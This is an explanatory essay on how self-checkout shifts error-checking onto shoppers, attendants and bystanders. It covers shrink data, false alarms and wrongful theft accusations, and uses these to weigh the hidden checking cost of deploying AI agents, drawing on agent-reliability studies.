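# How automation shifts error-checking onto users and bystanders, and how to count that cost before deploying an AI agent

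## What checking is, and what it means to shift it

A supermarket cashier records prices and takes payment, and she checks as she works. She spots the case of water on the bottom of the trolley, asks a young customer for identification before selling him wine, removes the extra charge when a yoghurt scans twice, and is responsible if the bill is wrong. Hardly anyone thinks of this checking as separate work, since one paid person does it in the same few minutes as the scanning. It becomes separate when a machine arrives, because the machine may record the prices but leave some of the checking to whoever is standing there.

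Self-checkout, where shoppers scan and pay for their own goods, is a familiar case of automation that shifts work onto users. American retailers first tried it in the 1990s. *Pseudo-Automation* (Moradi, Levy and Cheyre, 2025), a study of cashiers who work alongside the machines, reports that the share of US supermarkets with them rose from 6% to 38% between 1999 and 2003, and that by one industry measure 96% of grocery stores now have them. AI agents may repeat the pattern in offices and homes. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through other software, such as by sending messages or changing records. Somebody has to check whether the messages and records are right. An organisation considering an agent can estimate the labour it will save fairly easily, but the checking is harder to see.

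A typical self-checkout machine has a touch screen, a scanner and a bagging area with a scale under it. After each scan the machine compares the weight of what lands in the bag with the weight on file for that product, and stops if the two disagree. It also locks when a shopper tries to buy alcohol or delete an item, until the attendant (the shop worker who supervises a group of machines) approves. The cashier's old duties end up in several places:

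| Duty | Staffed lane | Self-checkout |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up prices, adding up the bill | Till | Machine |
| Scanning every item once | Cashier | Customer |
| Noticing an unscanned item | Cashier | Scale, if the item goes in the bag; cameras in some shops; otherwise the attendant |
| Confirming the buyer's age | Cashier | Attendant |
| Cancelling a wrong scan | Cashier | Attendant |
| Answering for mistakes | Cashier | Unclear |

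The third row doesn't show that some checking is lost. One store manager told Moradi and colleagues that some retailers train cashiers with the acronyms BOB ("bottom of the basket") and LISA ("look inside for all items"). A scale can't replace that habit, because an item left in the trolley adds no weight to the bag. Shoppers don't have this training, and they are also "less sanctionable" than employees, because a shop can't discipline them for carelessness and can do little else short of treating them as thieves.

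As for the last row, Mateescu and Elish (2019) found in *AI in Context* that retailers had generally come to accept theft losses as inevitable, though they still expected attendants to limit them. The researchers had expected to find that shops held attendants liable for thefts on their watch. Their study of farming and grocery retail, for the research institute Data & Society, drew on 15 interviews and about ten hours of observation, including time at a farm machinery show in Kentucky and with supermarket staff in Los Angeles.

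People can easily mistake human work for the machine's. When one of the two researchers put bananas on a self-checkout scanner, the right code appeared at once. She told the attendant she was impressed by the machine vision, but the attendant had seen the bananas and typed in the code from her own station. Mateescu and Elish call people in this position "human infrastructure", meaning the people a system needs in order to work properly. Something similar may have happened on a larger scale at Amazon's "Just Walk Out" shops, where cameras and sensors work out what each shopper has taken. The news site The Information reported in 2024 that about 1,000 workers in India had reviewed roughly 70% of the transactions in 2022. Amazon denied this and said the workers were labelling data to train the system.

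### Verification, monitoring and repair

Checking covers three sorts of work. Verification means finding out whether a result or action is correct, as when a shopper reads her receipt. Monitoring means watching a process while it runs, ready to step in, as when an attendant watches a row of machines. Repair means undoing or correcting an error. The checking burden is the time, money and skill this work requires of the person doing it, and the stress it causes them.

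The distinction between verification, monitoring and repair matters because each requires something different. Verification can often be done later, but the person doing it has to know the right answer. Monitoring has to be done as the work happens, and it takes attention even when nothing goes wrong. Repair requires the authority to correct the error. A shopper at a self-checkout may see within a second that the yoghurt has scanned twice, but still have to wait for an attendant to remove the extra charge.

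### Performed, dropped or passed on

When a machine takes over a task, each check that used to go with the task may pass to the machine, lapse, or fall to somebody else.

Petrol stations have examples of the first two. Before American stations became self-service, attendants who filled customers' cars also checked the oil and belts (Basker, Foster and Klimek, 2017, *Customer-Employee Substitution*). From the 1980s, new cars had warning lights that showed when the oil needed attention, so a machine took over much or all of that check. Checking belts and hoses at every fill-up became less common, because cars had improved enough to need it less often and self-service pumps had no attendant to open the bonnet. Supermarkets have an example of a check that somebody else inherits. Cashiers used to make sure that every item scanned once, and shoppers now do this themselves at self-checkouts.

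A check can lapse without loss if it wasn't catching errors. Basker and colleagues quote a station owner who remembered that it was easy to earn extra income "just by opening the hood of a car", which suggests that some of those inspections served the station at least as well as the driver. If the check was catching errors, they now continue until they hurt someone, who has to discover the problem and get it fixed. A company that stops verifying its invoices in effect hands the job to its customers, who will do it later and with less information.

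### Pseudo-automation and so-so technology

In research on self-service, Moradi and colleagues use the term "pseudo-automation" for technology that passes a worker's task to an unpaid customer instead of performing it. On this account, self-checkout hardly automates scanning, because the customer makes the same hand movements as the cashier did, at the same sort of scanner.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo coined the other term, "so-so technology", for machines that displace workers without making production much more efficient. Their usual examples are self-checkout and automated telephone menus. In Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality*, Acemoglu says these save firms a little money "but don't increase productivity by much". Nobody else gains much either, because a firm has no reason to hire more people or raise pay when its productivity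 has barely risen.

Pseudo-automation is about who does the work, while "so-so" is about how little the change achieves, so a change can be one without being the other. A robot that did all of a cashier's job slightly more cheaply than the cashier would be so-so, even though customers did none of the work. Self-service petrol may be the reverse. The driver does the attendant's work, but Basker and colleagues think true productivity may well have risen, because full-service attendants spend part of the day waiting for cars and self-service reduced that idle time.

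A firm deciding whether to install self-checkout compares the costs it pays, which don't include its customers' time. If a cashier needs two minutes for a basket and a shopper needs four, the kiosk doubles the labour in the transaction, but the firm may still save money. This weakens the argument by the MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future, quoted in Brookings' *Black Friday shopping season sheds light on self-checkout*, that the kiosks "likely do raise productivity by some amount" because otherwise firms would presumably have kept their cashiers.

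### How an AI agent works, and why its output needs checking

An agent is given a goal and works towards it in steps, whereas an ordinary chatbot answers a question and stops. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) gives the example of a request to help plan a wedding, for which the agent might look up venues and vendors, compare prices and draw up a timeline and a budget. A language model receives the goal and a description of the tools it can use, such as a web browser, an email account or a database, and produces a next step. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out that step and feeds the result back to the model, which produces another. This loop continues until the task is finished or something stops it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, counted a system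 as an agent only if it could plan towards a broad goal, work with little supervision, cope with vague instructions and make real changes through its tools.

That last property makes errors more serious, because a chatbot's bad advice has no effect until a person acts on it, whereas an agent may already have issued the refund. As Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* explains, an agent's behaviour depends on the model, the harness, the tools and the environment together, and the same agent reaches different data on a company laptop than on a personal phone. The developer, the organisation that builds the agent, can therefore test it carefully and still not know how it will behave for a particular deployer, the organisation that puts it to work and decides how to supervise it.

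Agents are often right, which makes the need for checking less obvious. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks five times under the same conditions. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because its result is predictable. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. One that succeeds in four of five runs scores only 0.36, even though it is usually right.

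Consistency was low for all the models. Although their abilities improved greatly over two years, their overall reliability improved only slightly. The most recent models broke rules much less often, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation in the customer-service tests.

An agent's work is harder to check when its errors are unpredictable. Suppose an agent handles 90 of 100 refund requests correctly. If the ten failures all involve foreign currency, a clerk can check the foreign-currency refunds and ignore the rest. If the failures can turn up anywhere, she has to check all 100 or let some errors through, and after a long run of correct refunds she will probably miss some anyway, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. It would help if the agent could flag doubtful results. When Rabanser and colleagues had models rate their own confidence, the newer models'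 ratings were better at separating successes from failures on the customer-service tasks, but not on the general ones. They conclude that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable working alone. AI coding assistants spread widely despite their errors because a person reviews the output before it takes effect, so part of such a product's reliability comes from its user.

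Users notice that they have to do the checking. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic had its own model, Claude, interview 80,508 of its users in December 2025. Unreliability was the most common worry, at 26.7%. That category included the complaint that having to verify everything defeats the purpose, but it also included invented facts and fake citations, so the figure doesn't measure how many people minded the checking itself.

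### Why the cost stays hidden

A shifted check doesn't appear in any budget. A shop's accounts include its cashiers' wages but not its shoppers' time, and official statistics have the same gap. Between 1972 and 1997, the share of American petrol stations with self-service pumps rose from 8% to 80%. Basker and colleagues estimate that customers supply about a quarter of the labour at self-service stations. If selling a given quantity of petrol takes four hours of work and drivers do one of them, the statistics record only three, so output per hour looks a third higher than it is.

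Lost time is also easy to overlook when it is spread over many people. If self-checkout took each shopper 20 seconds longer because of rescanning and waiting for the attendant, few would complain. Over 3,000 shoppers, though, the delay would add up to almost 17 hours, or about two working days.

The work of checking can also fall on people who have nobody to report it to. A user is someone who operates the machine, gives the agent its task or is served by it. A bystander is affected by the machine but neither deployed it nor chose to use it, like a stranger who gets an email from somebody else's agent and has to work out whether the meeting it proposes is real. Economists call a cost that falls on someone outside the decision that caused it an externality. A shopper's extra work is a fairly mild externality, because a shopper who has had enough can go to another shop, and the retailer will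 eventually lose business. The stranger can't put that pressure on whoever deployed the agent, because they aren't a customer.

A bystander may not know that there is an agent to complain about. Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that 21 of the 30 products in their index disclose by default, to users or third parties, that they are AI, though some may do so without documenting it. Agents that browse the web also act on sites whose owners may have no relationship with the developer and no way to negotiate terms. Employees are easier to reach, but they aren't always asked. Brookings quotes a cashier of 41 years who said that her chain's new self-checkout system hurt the body and that nobody had come to find out how it was working.

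### When people want the work

Shifting work onto customers is not wrong in itself. Grocery customers once handed a list to a clerk, who fetched and measured everything. In 1916 the first Piggly Wiggly shop let them walk the aisles and take goods off the shelves, and shops of that kind became the norm. Many people like self-checkout because, as Ulrich (2026) notes in *The cost of convenience*, they wait less and deal with fewer people. Some would also rather not have a cashier handle what they are buying. The work may also take little extra time or effort, as at a petrol pump, where the driver has to be present anyway.

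The number of people using self-checkout doesn't by itself show that shoppers prefer it. Store managers told Mateescu and Elish that self-checkout gave shoppers faster service and freed cashiers for other tasks. Cashiers told them that management deliberately understaffed the checkout lanes until frustrated customers gave up and used the machines. Head offices typically set targets for the share of shoppers using self-checkout, and one shop was working towards 30%. Ulrich reports the same complaint about understaffing from a Canadian union. Cashiers and unions have an interest in making this complaint, but if a shopper uses a machine because the only open till has nine people waiting, his choice is little evidence of what he prefers.

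## Self-checkout: mistakes, theft and who pays

Shrink is the stock a retailer loses to theft, error and damage, usually given as a share of sales. Retailers measure it by counting the stock on the shelves and comparing that with what should be left according to their purchase and sales records. Many shops count only once a year, so a bottle of wine that disappears in March may not be missed until December. By then nobody can tell whether a thief took it, a delivery came up short or a barcode failed to scan. Anyone who wants to know how much self-checkout adds to shrink therefore has to estimate it.

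Much of that work comes from ECR Retail Loss, an industry group in which retailers and manufacturers share research on lost stock. Criminologist Matt Hopkins led its largest study, the *Self-Checkout Loss Report 2026*, which covers 39 retailers with a combined yearly turnover of €1 trillion. According to the University of Leicester, where Hopkins works, 54% of transactions went through self-checkout, and store losses rose by 22% on average in the first year after the machines arrived. Self-checkout accounts for only 41% of sales because shoppers use it for smaller baskets, according to *Self-checkout registers lead to significantly higher shrinkage* (Neerman, 2026).

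Hopkins also found that shops with self-checkout lost 33% more than shops without it. Retail Customer Experience's *Self-checkout shrink problem ongoing* (2026) describes the two groups as comparable, but retailers choose where to put the machines rather than assigning them at random. If they favour busy city-centre shops, which may lose more stock anyway, part of the 33% difference may be due to location. The 22% rise is less open to this objection because it compares losses before and after the machines came in. It would still include the effect of anything else that changed that year, such as a cut in staff or a local wave of shoplifting. The effect also varied widely between retailers, types of shop and customers, so neither average reliably predicts the effect on a particular shop.

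The retailers were volunteers too. ECR Retail Loss announced in *New Research* that it planned to collect data from the 100 or more retailers in its self-checkout working group. A company that joins such a group probably has a larger problem than most, or watches it more closely. The sponsor's members own the machines and have no obvious reason to exaggerate their losses, but they do have a reason to welcome the conclusion that they can manage those losses without removing the machines. Firms that sell cameras and other controls gain from large loss figures, and one of them, Everseen, helped pay for the group's 2022 study.

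### How the losses happen

In a missed scan, an item goes past the scanner and into the bag without registering. The barcode may be creased, or the shopper's thumb may be covering it. In a look-up error, the shopper picks the wrong item from the on-screen menu for goods without a barcode, such as loose fruit. Choosing carrots while weighing grapes, for example, gives a lower price. In a walkaway, the shopper scans the goods and starts to pay, but leaves with them even though the payment hasn't gone through.

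The University of Leicester gives a frequency for missed scans and look-up errors and an average cost for all three, so it is possible to work out what they cost a shop over 10,000 self-checkout transactions:

| Loss | How often | Average cost | Cost per 10,000 transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed scan | 1% to 4.8% of transactions | €2.50 | €250 to €1,200 |
| Look-up error | 0.18% to 0.2% of transactions | €1.50 | €27 to €30 |
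| Walkaway | Much rarer | €88 | €88 for each one |

Walkaways can cost as much as missed scans even if they are rare. Three walkaways per 10,000 transactions would cost €264, more than the low figure for missed scans, and 14 would cost €1,232, more than the high figure. A retailer that ranked its problems by frequency would put walkaways near the bottom and might ignore half its losses.

It is unclear how common walkaways are. ECR Retail Loss questioned 18 retailers in 2025 for *Tackling the Self-Checkout “Walkaway” Problem*. The few that measure walkaways typically put them at 0.3% to 0.7% of self-checkout sales, and some retailers thought they made up 20% to 30% of self-checkout losses. Together, those answers would put total losses at between 1% and 3.5% of self-checkout sales, far above what researchers have measured for missed scans. Several retailers admitted that they had no reliable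 data. The retailers did agree that some walkaways are accidents. A contactless payment can meet a "soft decline", where the bank requires the shopper to insert the card and enter a PIN, but a shopper who has tapped the card and heard a beep may reasonably think that everything is paid for.

Some mistakes cost the shop nothing at the till. A shopper buying six tins of cat food in three flavours may scan one tin six times. The bill is right but the stock record is wrong, so the shop reorders the wrong flavours and another customer finds an empty shelf.

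Other mistakes cost the shopper money. *Self-Checkout in Retail* (2018), an earlier study for the same industry group, examined audits of shoppers who scan items with a handheld scanner as they go round the shop. At the three retailers with good enough records, 23% of the wrongly scanned items had been scanned too many times, so the customer had overpaid. The study subtracts these overpayments from the retailers' losses. Across five retailers, all the errors together came to 0.52% of sales made with handheld scanners, but the net loss was only 0.31%. This is a fair way to work out a retailer's position, but money lost by one customer then makes the losses caused by another look smaller. An employee who checks a handful of items will rarely notice an overpayment, because finding a double scan takes a full re-scan of the basket, so in practice the shopper has to find it on the receipt.

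### Theft or mistake

*Self-Checkout in Retail* concluded that nobody could say with any confidence whether a missed scan was deliberate, even when people studied the footage. A thief who slides a steak past the scanner leaves the same record as a parent distracted by a toddler. The study drew on two companies with combined self-checkout sales of €72 billion. One used software and human observers to spot goods that crossed the scanning area without appearing on the bill, and the other had trained observers watch video of every self-checkout transaction in 20 shops for a week.

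Retailers' estimates of the share of losses due to theft vary widely, from 6% to 80% in the 2026 study. Some of that spread may reflect real differences between shops, but few of the estimates are based on research. *Global Study on Self-checkout in Retail* (Beck, 2022) surveyed 93 retailers, who estimated on average that 43% of losses at fixed machines were malicious. Only 32% of the retailers had done any research to support their answer, and that group's average was 41%. Most respondents worked in loss prevention.

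Reports of the 2026 study also differ on whether to blame theft or mistakes. The Grocer presented the 22% rise as an increase in losses "through theft", but in the same article Colin Peacock of ECR Retail Loss said that ordinary people making everyday mistakes cause most of the loss. A range of 6% to 80% is too wide to support either claim.

There is good evidence that honest mistakes are common, though nobody can say what share of errors they make up. Overpayments are part of that evidence, since hardly anyone means to pay twice for the same item. But they can't be used to estimate theft, because forgetting to scan an item is probably easier than scanning it twice, and audits are worse at finding double scans. So 23 overpayments in every 100 errors don't imply that there were also 23 innocent missed scans and that the remaining 54 errors were thefts.

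The items shoppers fail to scan are also hard to explain as theft alone. One British grocer gave the 2018 study a year of audit records covering 486,000 unscanned items. The most frequent was the reusable carrier bag, which many people may think they already own or feel should be free. The costliest was a 20-pack of Budweiser, but the packs carried several barcodes, which the retailer thought was confusing people. A product with both a shipping barcode and a retail one may appear to have scanned when it hasn't. The layout of the machines doesn't help. Gamman, Ekblom and Doruff worked with four retailers for *Self-Checkout* (2020) and found machines "plonked" wherever there was room.

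This uncertainty matters to anyone designing a check. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 transactions include a missed scan, which is within the range Hopkins reports. If 6% of them are deliberate, 18 people are stealing and 282 made a mistake; if 80% are deliberate, 240 are stealing and 60 made a mistake. These counts are rough, because the retailers' estimates are for shares of losses, not of incidents. A shop that treated every missed scan as an attempted theft would wrongly treat between 60 and 282 people as thieves, even if its cameras never made an error. Better cameras can't solve this, because they show that an item wasn't scanned but not whether the shopper meant to skip it.

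Checking only whether an item is on the bill avoids having to judge the shopper's intent. If the item isn't there, the remedy is to scan it. Hopkins told The Grocer that the biggest gains come from making accuracy easier for customers, "not from trying to read their intent". Some retailers had reached the same view by 2018. One told the researchers that attendants should stand shoulder to shoulder with the shopper and treat a possible theft as a chance to teach the shopper how to use the machine. The same reasoning applies when a company reviews how its staff supervise an AI agent. The log may show that someone approved a wrong payment, but not whether they misread it, were in a hurry or knew it was wrong.

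One objection is that this makes theft low-risk, since a shopper who hides a steak at worst has to scan it when asked. The 2018 study warned that low risk tempts opportunists. Convenience Store reports that some retailers expect shoppers to adapt by switching barcodes, stacking products so that one hides another, or finding ways to make a payment fail. The objection has some force, but it supports looking at repeated behaviour more than accusing people over one item. Ten unscanned steaks on ten visits are much stronger evidence of theft than one. Some retailers with handheld scanners already use a customer's history to choose whom to audit. That requires knowing who the customer is, though, and Beck found that 71% of the retailers offering handheld scanners did not verify users' details.

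### The one-basis-point rule

Beck (2011), in *Self-Scan Checkouts and Retail Loss*, judged that the data then available suggested self-checkout had little effect on losses. Seven years later, *Self-Checkout in Retail* overturned that view and supplied a rule of thumb that shrink rises by one basis point (0.01% of the shop's total sales) for every 1% of sales that goes through fixed self-checkout machines. The shop therefore loses an extra €1 for every €100 that shoppers put through the machines. A shop with half its sales at self-checkout should expect to lose an extra 0.5% of all its sales.

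The figure of one basis point was partly a judgement. The video data gave 0.44 basis points and covered only missed scans. The author raised this to allow for walkaways and look-up errors, relying on interviews and personal experience as well as the other data. But both retailers that supplied the video data had switched off their bagging scales, so they may have had more missed scans than usual.

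A separate comparison of about 2,000 shops gave a result fairly close to the rule. Shops with 55% to 60% of transactions at self-checkout had shrink up to 21 basis points higher than shops in the low 30s, or a little under one basis point for each extra percentage point. But the study couldn't match these shops for size or location, so the result supports the rule only weakly.

An increase in losses equal to 0.5% of sales can sound large or moderate depending on how much a retailer was already losing. *Self-Checkout in Retail* compared it with average grocery shrink of 0.67% of sales and reported a 75% increase in losses. Beck's 2022 survey compared the same 0.5% with shrink of 1.5% and put the increase at 30%.

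This makes it hard to say whether the 2026 findings support the rule. With 41% of sales at self-checkout, the rule predicts extra losses of 41 basis points. If other shops lose 0.67% of sales, losses 33% higher would mean an extra 22 basis points, about half the prediction. If they lose 1.5%, the same 33% would mean an extra 50 basis points, more than predicted. A manager who wants to use any of these percentages first needs to know what the shop's own shrink was before the machines went in.

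Two reports on the trend seem to conflict but can both be true. Convenience Store reports that total losses are no higher than in 2018 and takes this as a sign that the industry is learning to manage self-checkout. The Grocer reports that self-checkout losses have grown as a share of store sales. According to a newsletter by Dremin, a weaker source that appears to draw on the full study, losses barely changed as a share of self-checkout sales, from 0.44% in 2018 to 0.46% more recently, but rose from 0.12% to 0.28% of all store sales. On these figures, shoppers are no more accurate or honest than they were, but more of the shop's sales now depend on their accuracy and honesty.

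If total losses stayed level while the self-checkout part more than doubled, other losses must have fallen. Retailers may have become better at stopping other theft. They may also have installed cameras that let them trace previously unexplained losses to self-checkout, in which case part of the increase comes from better records. Everseen's *Retail Shrink Statistics* says that executives at Kroger, Target and other American chains reported falling shrink in early 2026, but that the reason isn't clear.

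Dremin's newsletter also gives a new rule that moving 10% of transactions to self-checkout costs 0.30% to 0.48% of total sales. The rule is unsuitable for planning because at 54% of transactions it implies losses of 1.6% to 2.6% of sales, at least five times the newsletter's own figure of 0.28%.

### What reduced the losses

The most promising result is that customers correct themselves in more than 80% of cases when the machine detects a possible missed scan and an on-screen message asks them to check or rescan the item. The message reaches the person holding the item, who can fix the mistake in seconds. It also works on thieves, who get a chance to change their minds without a public confrontation.

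Still, the 80% is a share of prompts, so it leaves out every missed scan that the machine did not detect. Hopkins also found that technology for identifying missed scans reduced losses by only 9%, which seems very little if four in five shoppers correct the error when prompted. Perhaps the systems miss most of these errors, or perhaps the shoppers who ignore the prompt have the expensive items. The two results may also come from different retailers. Whatever the reason, a high correction rate is a poor guide to how much money a prompt will save.

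Personal display monitors, which show shoppers live footage of themselves as they scan, reduced losses by 12%. Exit gates are meant to prevent walkaways, in which shoppers leave without paying. They open only for shoppers who can show they have paid, usually by scanning a receipt, so someone whose card was declined finds out before leaving. One retailer had 28% fewer walkaways after installing them. This is useful because, according to Convenience Store, most technology for detecting missed scans isn't built to catch walkaways.

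The Grocer adds that one retailer's gates cut store losses by 30 to 40 basis points over 12 months. That is surprisingly large, because the one-basis-point rule predicts only 50 basis points of extra loss from all causes in a shop with half its sales at self-checkout, so the gates would have removed most of it. The gates may also have stopped people who had never gone near a till, or losses there may have been unusually high to begin with. Retailers tend to try such measures where they have the worst problems, and a shop in its worst year will often improve somewhat anyway.

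Scales are the oldest control, and the evidence for them is mixed. At one grocer in the 2018 study, losses were 52% higher in shops whose self-checkout machines checked weights than in shops without self-checkout, and 147% higher in shops whose machines didn't check weights. However, only 32 shops had machines without scales, compared with 740 that had machines with them. Retailers in Beck's 2022 survey ranked scales as their most effective control, though Beck warns that the ranking reflects informed opinion rather than evaluations.

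Spot checks, in which an employee re-scans a few of the items in a trolley, appear to miss most trolleys with errors. In the 2018 study, five retailers carried out 17 million of these partial audits on customers with handheld scanners and found an error in 2.88% of them. One grocer also re-scanned everything in nearly 20,000 randomly chosen trolleys and found an error in 43.4%. The comparison isn't exact because the full audits came from a single company, but if customers at all these retailers were about equally accurate, the partial audits missed roughly 14 of every 15 trolleys with errors.

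Simple probability explains much of the gap. Suppose a shopper has 100 items and has failed to scan two. An employee who checks five at random has about a one in ten chance of picking at least one of the two. Otherwise, the employee sends the shopper on and the shop records a clean audit.

Probability also explains why large baskets so often contain mistakes. If the chance of a mistake on each item is q, and mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in n items is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. A q of 1.8% gives a 30% chance of a mistake in a basket of 20 items and 60% in a basket of 50, matching the 2018 study. For 100 items it gives 84%, slightly below the study's figure of almost 90%. A shopper who scans more than 98% of items correctly is therefore still likely to make a mistake in a big weekly shop, and retailers offer handheld scanners mainly to people doing shops of that kind.

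### False alarms and wrongful accusations

Every control that catches missed scans will sometimes stop a shopper who has done nothing wrong. Scales do this whenever the weight on file for a product is out of date. ECR Retail Loss' *Self Checkout* reports that scales can cause many false interventions and that early camera systems were often wrong too, although their makers say newer versions are much better. The two companies behind the 2018 video data had turned off their scales mainly to reduce alerts. Too many false alerts also wear out the people who respond to them. Retail TouchPoints' *How Computer Vision is Reducing Shrink and Reshaping Store Operations* describes shop teams that begin to ignore the alerts, so the control stops working while shoppers still have to wait.

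Even a good detector produces many false alarms when most people scan correctly. If a camera system monitors the same 10,000 transactions, detects half of the 300 missed scans and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,700 transactions, it will raise 150 correct alarms and 97 false ones. About two in five of the people it stops will have scanned everything. If 6% of the missed scans are theft, nine of the 247 people stopped are thieves; if 80% are, the number is 120. The attendant can't tell whether a given person is a thief, and even at the higher estimate, more than half of the people stopped are honest.

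A false alarm that only puts a message on a screen delays the shopper by a few seconds and perhaps embarrasses them. The harm is far greater when a person or a company acts on the alarm as proof of theft. In The Daily Dot's *A Woman Said Walmart Detained Her Over a Piece of Steak* (2026), a shopper says Walmart employees detained her and called the police because they thought she hadn't scanned and paid for a steak. Surveillance footage showed that she had, and the shop gave her $1,000. It would take more than 300 missed scans, at €2.50 each, to cost Walmart as much.

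An electrician at a Ford truck plant in Kentucky bought a $1.95 cookie from the plant's self-checkout pantry, which is run by the catering company Aramark. According to Bureau of AI's *Ford and Aramark sued by ex-worker* (2026), he alleges that Aramark's AI surveillance system flagged the purchase as theft although his debit card had been charged, and that Ford fired him without checking the payment records. Kentucky's unemployment office found that he had not lost his job through misconduct. Ford reversed the dismissal after Aramark acknowledged the charge. He is now suing both companies for defamation, seeking more than $75,000 plus punitive damages.

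Shops and shoppers sometimes disagree about whether an employee accused the shopper of theft. A Wisconsin lawyer is suing Walmart, saying that employees accused her of theft at a self-checkout because she is Black. Law360's *Walmart Fights Black Atty's Theft Accusation In Bias Suit* reports that Walmart says its employees asked her to move to another till because she had scanned her items incorrectly. If a shop can't tell theft from error, its employees may well think they are correcting a mistake while the customer thinks they are accusing her of theft.

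Nobody knows how often shops accuse people wrongly. A few cases that reached the press or a court can't establish a rate, and a shopper who is stopped, searched and sent home has little reason to report it to anyone keeping count. In the steak and cookie cases, the companies could have checked before they acted, because Walmart had the footage and Aramark had a record of the payment. Checking would probably have taken a few minutes, but the electrician lost his job and had to contest the dismissal before anyone acknowledged that he had paid.

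## Self-checkout: reassigned staff and stores that reversed course

When a scale or camera flags a possible missed scan, an attendant usually has to go over and deal with it. The attendant is often a cashier spending part of her shift away from the till. Moradi and colleagues interviewed 22 current and former cashiers in 15 US states, all of whom had worked both staffed lanes and self-checkout in the same shop.

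A cashier at a till serves one customer at a time, but at self-checkout several customers may need help at once. One cashier described running between machines to scan IDs and take off discounts while managers pressed for customers to move through quickly. An attendant who is cancelling a wrong scan at one machine can't watch the others. According to a supermarket cashier, some thieves work in pairs, and one sets off an alert to draw the attendant away.

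Self-checkout also changes how staff and customers talk to each other. An attendant rarely speaks to a customer until something has gone wrong, by which time the customer may be annoyed and the attendant may have a rule to enforce. Some cashiers avoided conflict by blaming the machine. Others gave unusually attentive service to people they wanted to watch, which Moradi and colleagues call "hyperservicing". Shops that ask attendants to police customers still expect them not to offend anyone, and the stress of doing both is part of the checking burden.

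The staffed lanes also became harder to work, because shoppers with a few simple items went to the machines and those with full trolleys stayed. Cashiers described scanning and bagging huge loads without help, sometimes while managers timed them. If half of a cashier's customers need one minute and the other half need five, she averages three minutes per customer. If all the quick customers then move to self-checkout, her average rises to five minutes, even though she works as fast as before.

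But some cashiers enjoyed the variety or found it easier to stand by until a customer needed them, and one at a petrol station had more time to make drinks and stock shelves. Moradi and colleagues found their first ten interviewees through a worker-rights group and the Reddit forum r/retailhell, where complaints are common. To balance this, they recruited the other 12 through Facebook advertisements, and they noticed no meaningful difference between the two groups. However, 20 of the 22 were still working as cashiers, so the study includes hardly anyone who had lost a job to the machines or quit because of them.

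### One attendant, many machines

ECR Retail Loss' *Working on the ‘Front Line’ of Retail Self-checkout* (2022), a much larger survey, gives some idea of how common these problems are. It surveyed 6,170 attendants online at nine large retailers in Europe, the United States and Australia. Most (59%) usually worked alone, and 38% of those who worked alone supervised seven or more machines. A quarter of respondents said they couldn't monitor all their machines, and another 38% said they could only when the shop was quiet.

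Among attendants with one to four machines, 47% said they could manage, compared with 26% of those with nine or more. Shops with more machines probably also have more customers, which may explain part of the difference. Even with four or fewer machines, about half of the attendants had trouble at least some of the time.

A rough calculation shows how adding machines strains a single attendant. Suppose each machine serves 15 shoppers an hour, a third of them need help, and each problem takes the attendant 45 seconds on average. She spends 15 minutes of every hour fixing problems with four machines, and 30 minutes with eight. If problems arise at random and vary in length, the average wait for her is about u/(1 − u) times the average time she takes to fix a problem, where u is the share of her time spent fixing them. The wait is then about 15 seconds with four machines and 45 seconds with eight.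 The true waits would be a little shorter, because a stopped machine can't raise a second alert. Doubling the machines therefore roughly triples the wait, and it leaves the attendant a third less time to watch for missed scans.

Many interruptions come from the shop's own rules and controls. Age checks interrupted 62% of attendants many times an hour, removing security tags 59%, and weight alerts 56%. Asked to rank their duties, 55% put helping the shopper first and only 18% put preventing misuse first. Retailers that count on attendants to limit theft are therefore relying on people who mostly don't see that as their main job.

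Training has become shorter. In a similar survey in 2011, two-thirds of attendants had received at least a day of training. By 2022, 35% of those with any training had received only about an hour, and a quarter of all respondents had received none or weren't sure. Among attendants with a day or more of training, 53% felt able to monitor all their customers, compared with 35% of those with an hour. Retailers that train people properly may also staff their shops better, so training may not explain the whole gap.

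Of the roughly 4,500 attendants who answered a question on violence and verbal abuse, 32% said it happened at least weekly in their self-checkout area. The figure was 44% for those who worked there daily and 15% for those who worked there less often, no doubt partly because daily workers are present for more incidents. Reports of abuse also rose with the number of machines. ECR Retail Loss suspects that slow help frustrates customers, but an area with nine machines also serves more people than one with three, so it would have more incidents even if each customer were equally likely to be abusive.

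The nine retailers volunteered, and one of them supplied 3,072 of the responses, almost exactly half. The camera company Everseen gave an extra grant for the research. 96% of attendants said additional staff would help, and the study's comment on this is "who wouldn't?!" The coping figures are also self-assessments, so they may not match how many missed scans attendants catch.

### Do the machines cause understaffing?

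Retailers buy self-checkout partly to save on cashiers, so a store with machines would normally have fewer staff, but it is understaffed only if the remaining staff can't get the work done. *Please Wait, Help is on the Way* (Eom and Schneider, 2024) compares 14,778 workers at large retail and food chains, using data from the Shift Project, a survey of American service workers. In workplaces with self-checkout, 29% said there were always too few people to get all the work done, compared with 23% in workplaces without it. Including those who answered "often", the figures were 61% and 52%.

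The machines may not be the cause of this association. The comparison adjusts for workers' age, sex, education, pay, length of service and several other characteristics, but the listed adjustments don't include the type or size of shop. Self-checkout was reported by 58% of grocery workers, compared with 5% of clothing shop workers, and grocery stores may be short of staff for other reasons. Understaffing also varies between chains by far more than six percentage points. At Trader Joe's, 3% of workers said their store was always understaffed, compared with 47% at the pharmacy chain CVS. If chains that keep staffing low also tend to buy machines, the gap would appear even if the machines had no effect on staffing.

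A store can also be short of staff before it gets self-checkout. A convenience store manager told Moradi and colleagues that he had asked for a third employee to replace one who had retired. The company installed a self-checkout machine instead, and the general manager joked, "Here's your third employee." At a health-food shop, the company cut the budget for checkout staff when the machines arrived, but nobody lost hours because the shop had never found enough workers to use the full budget.

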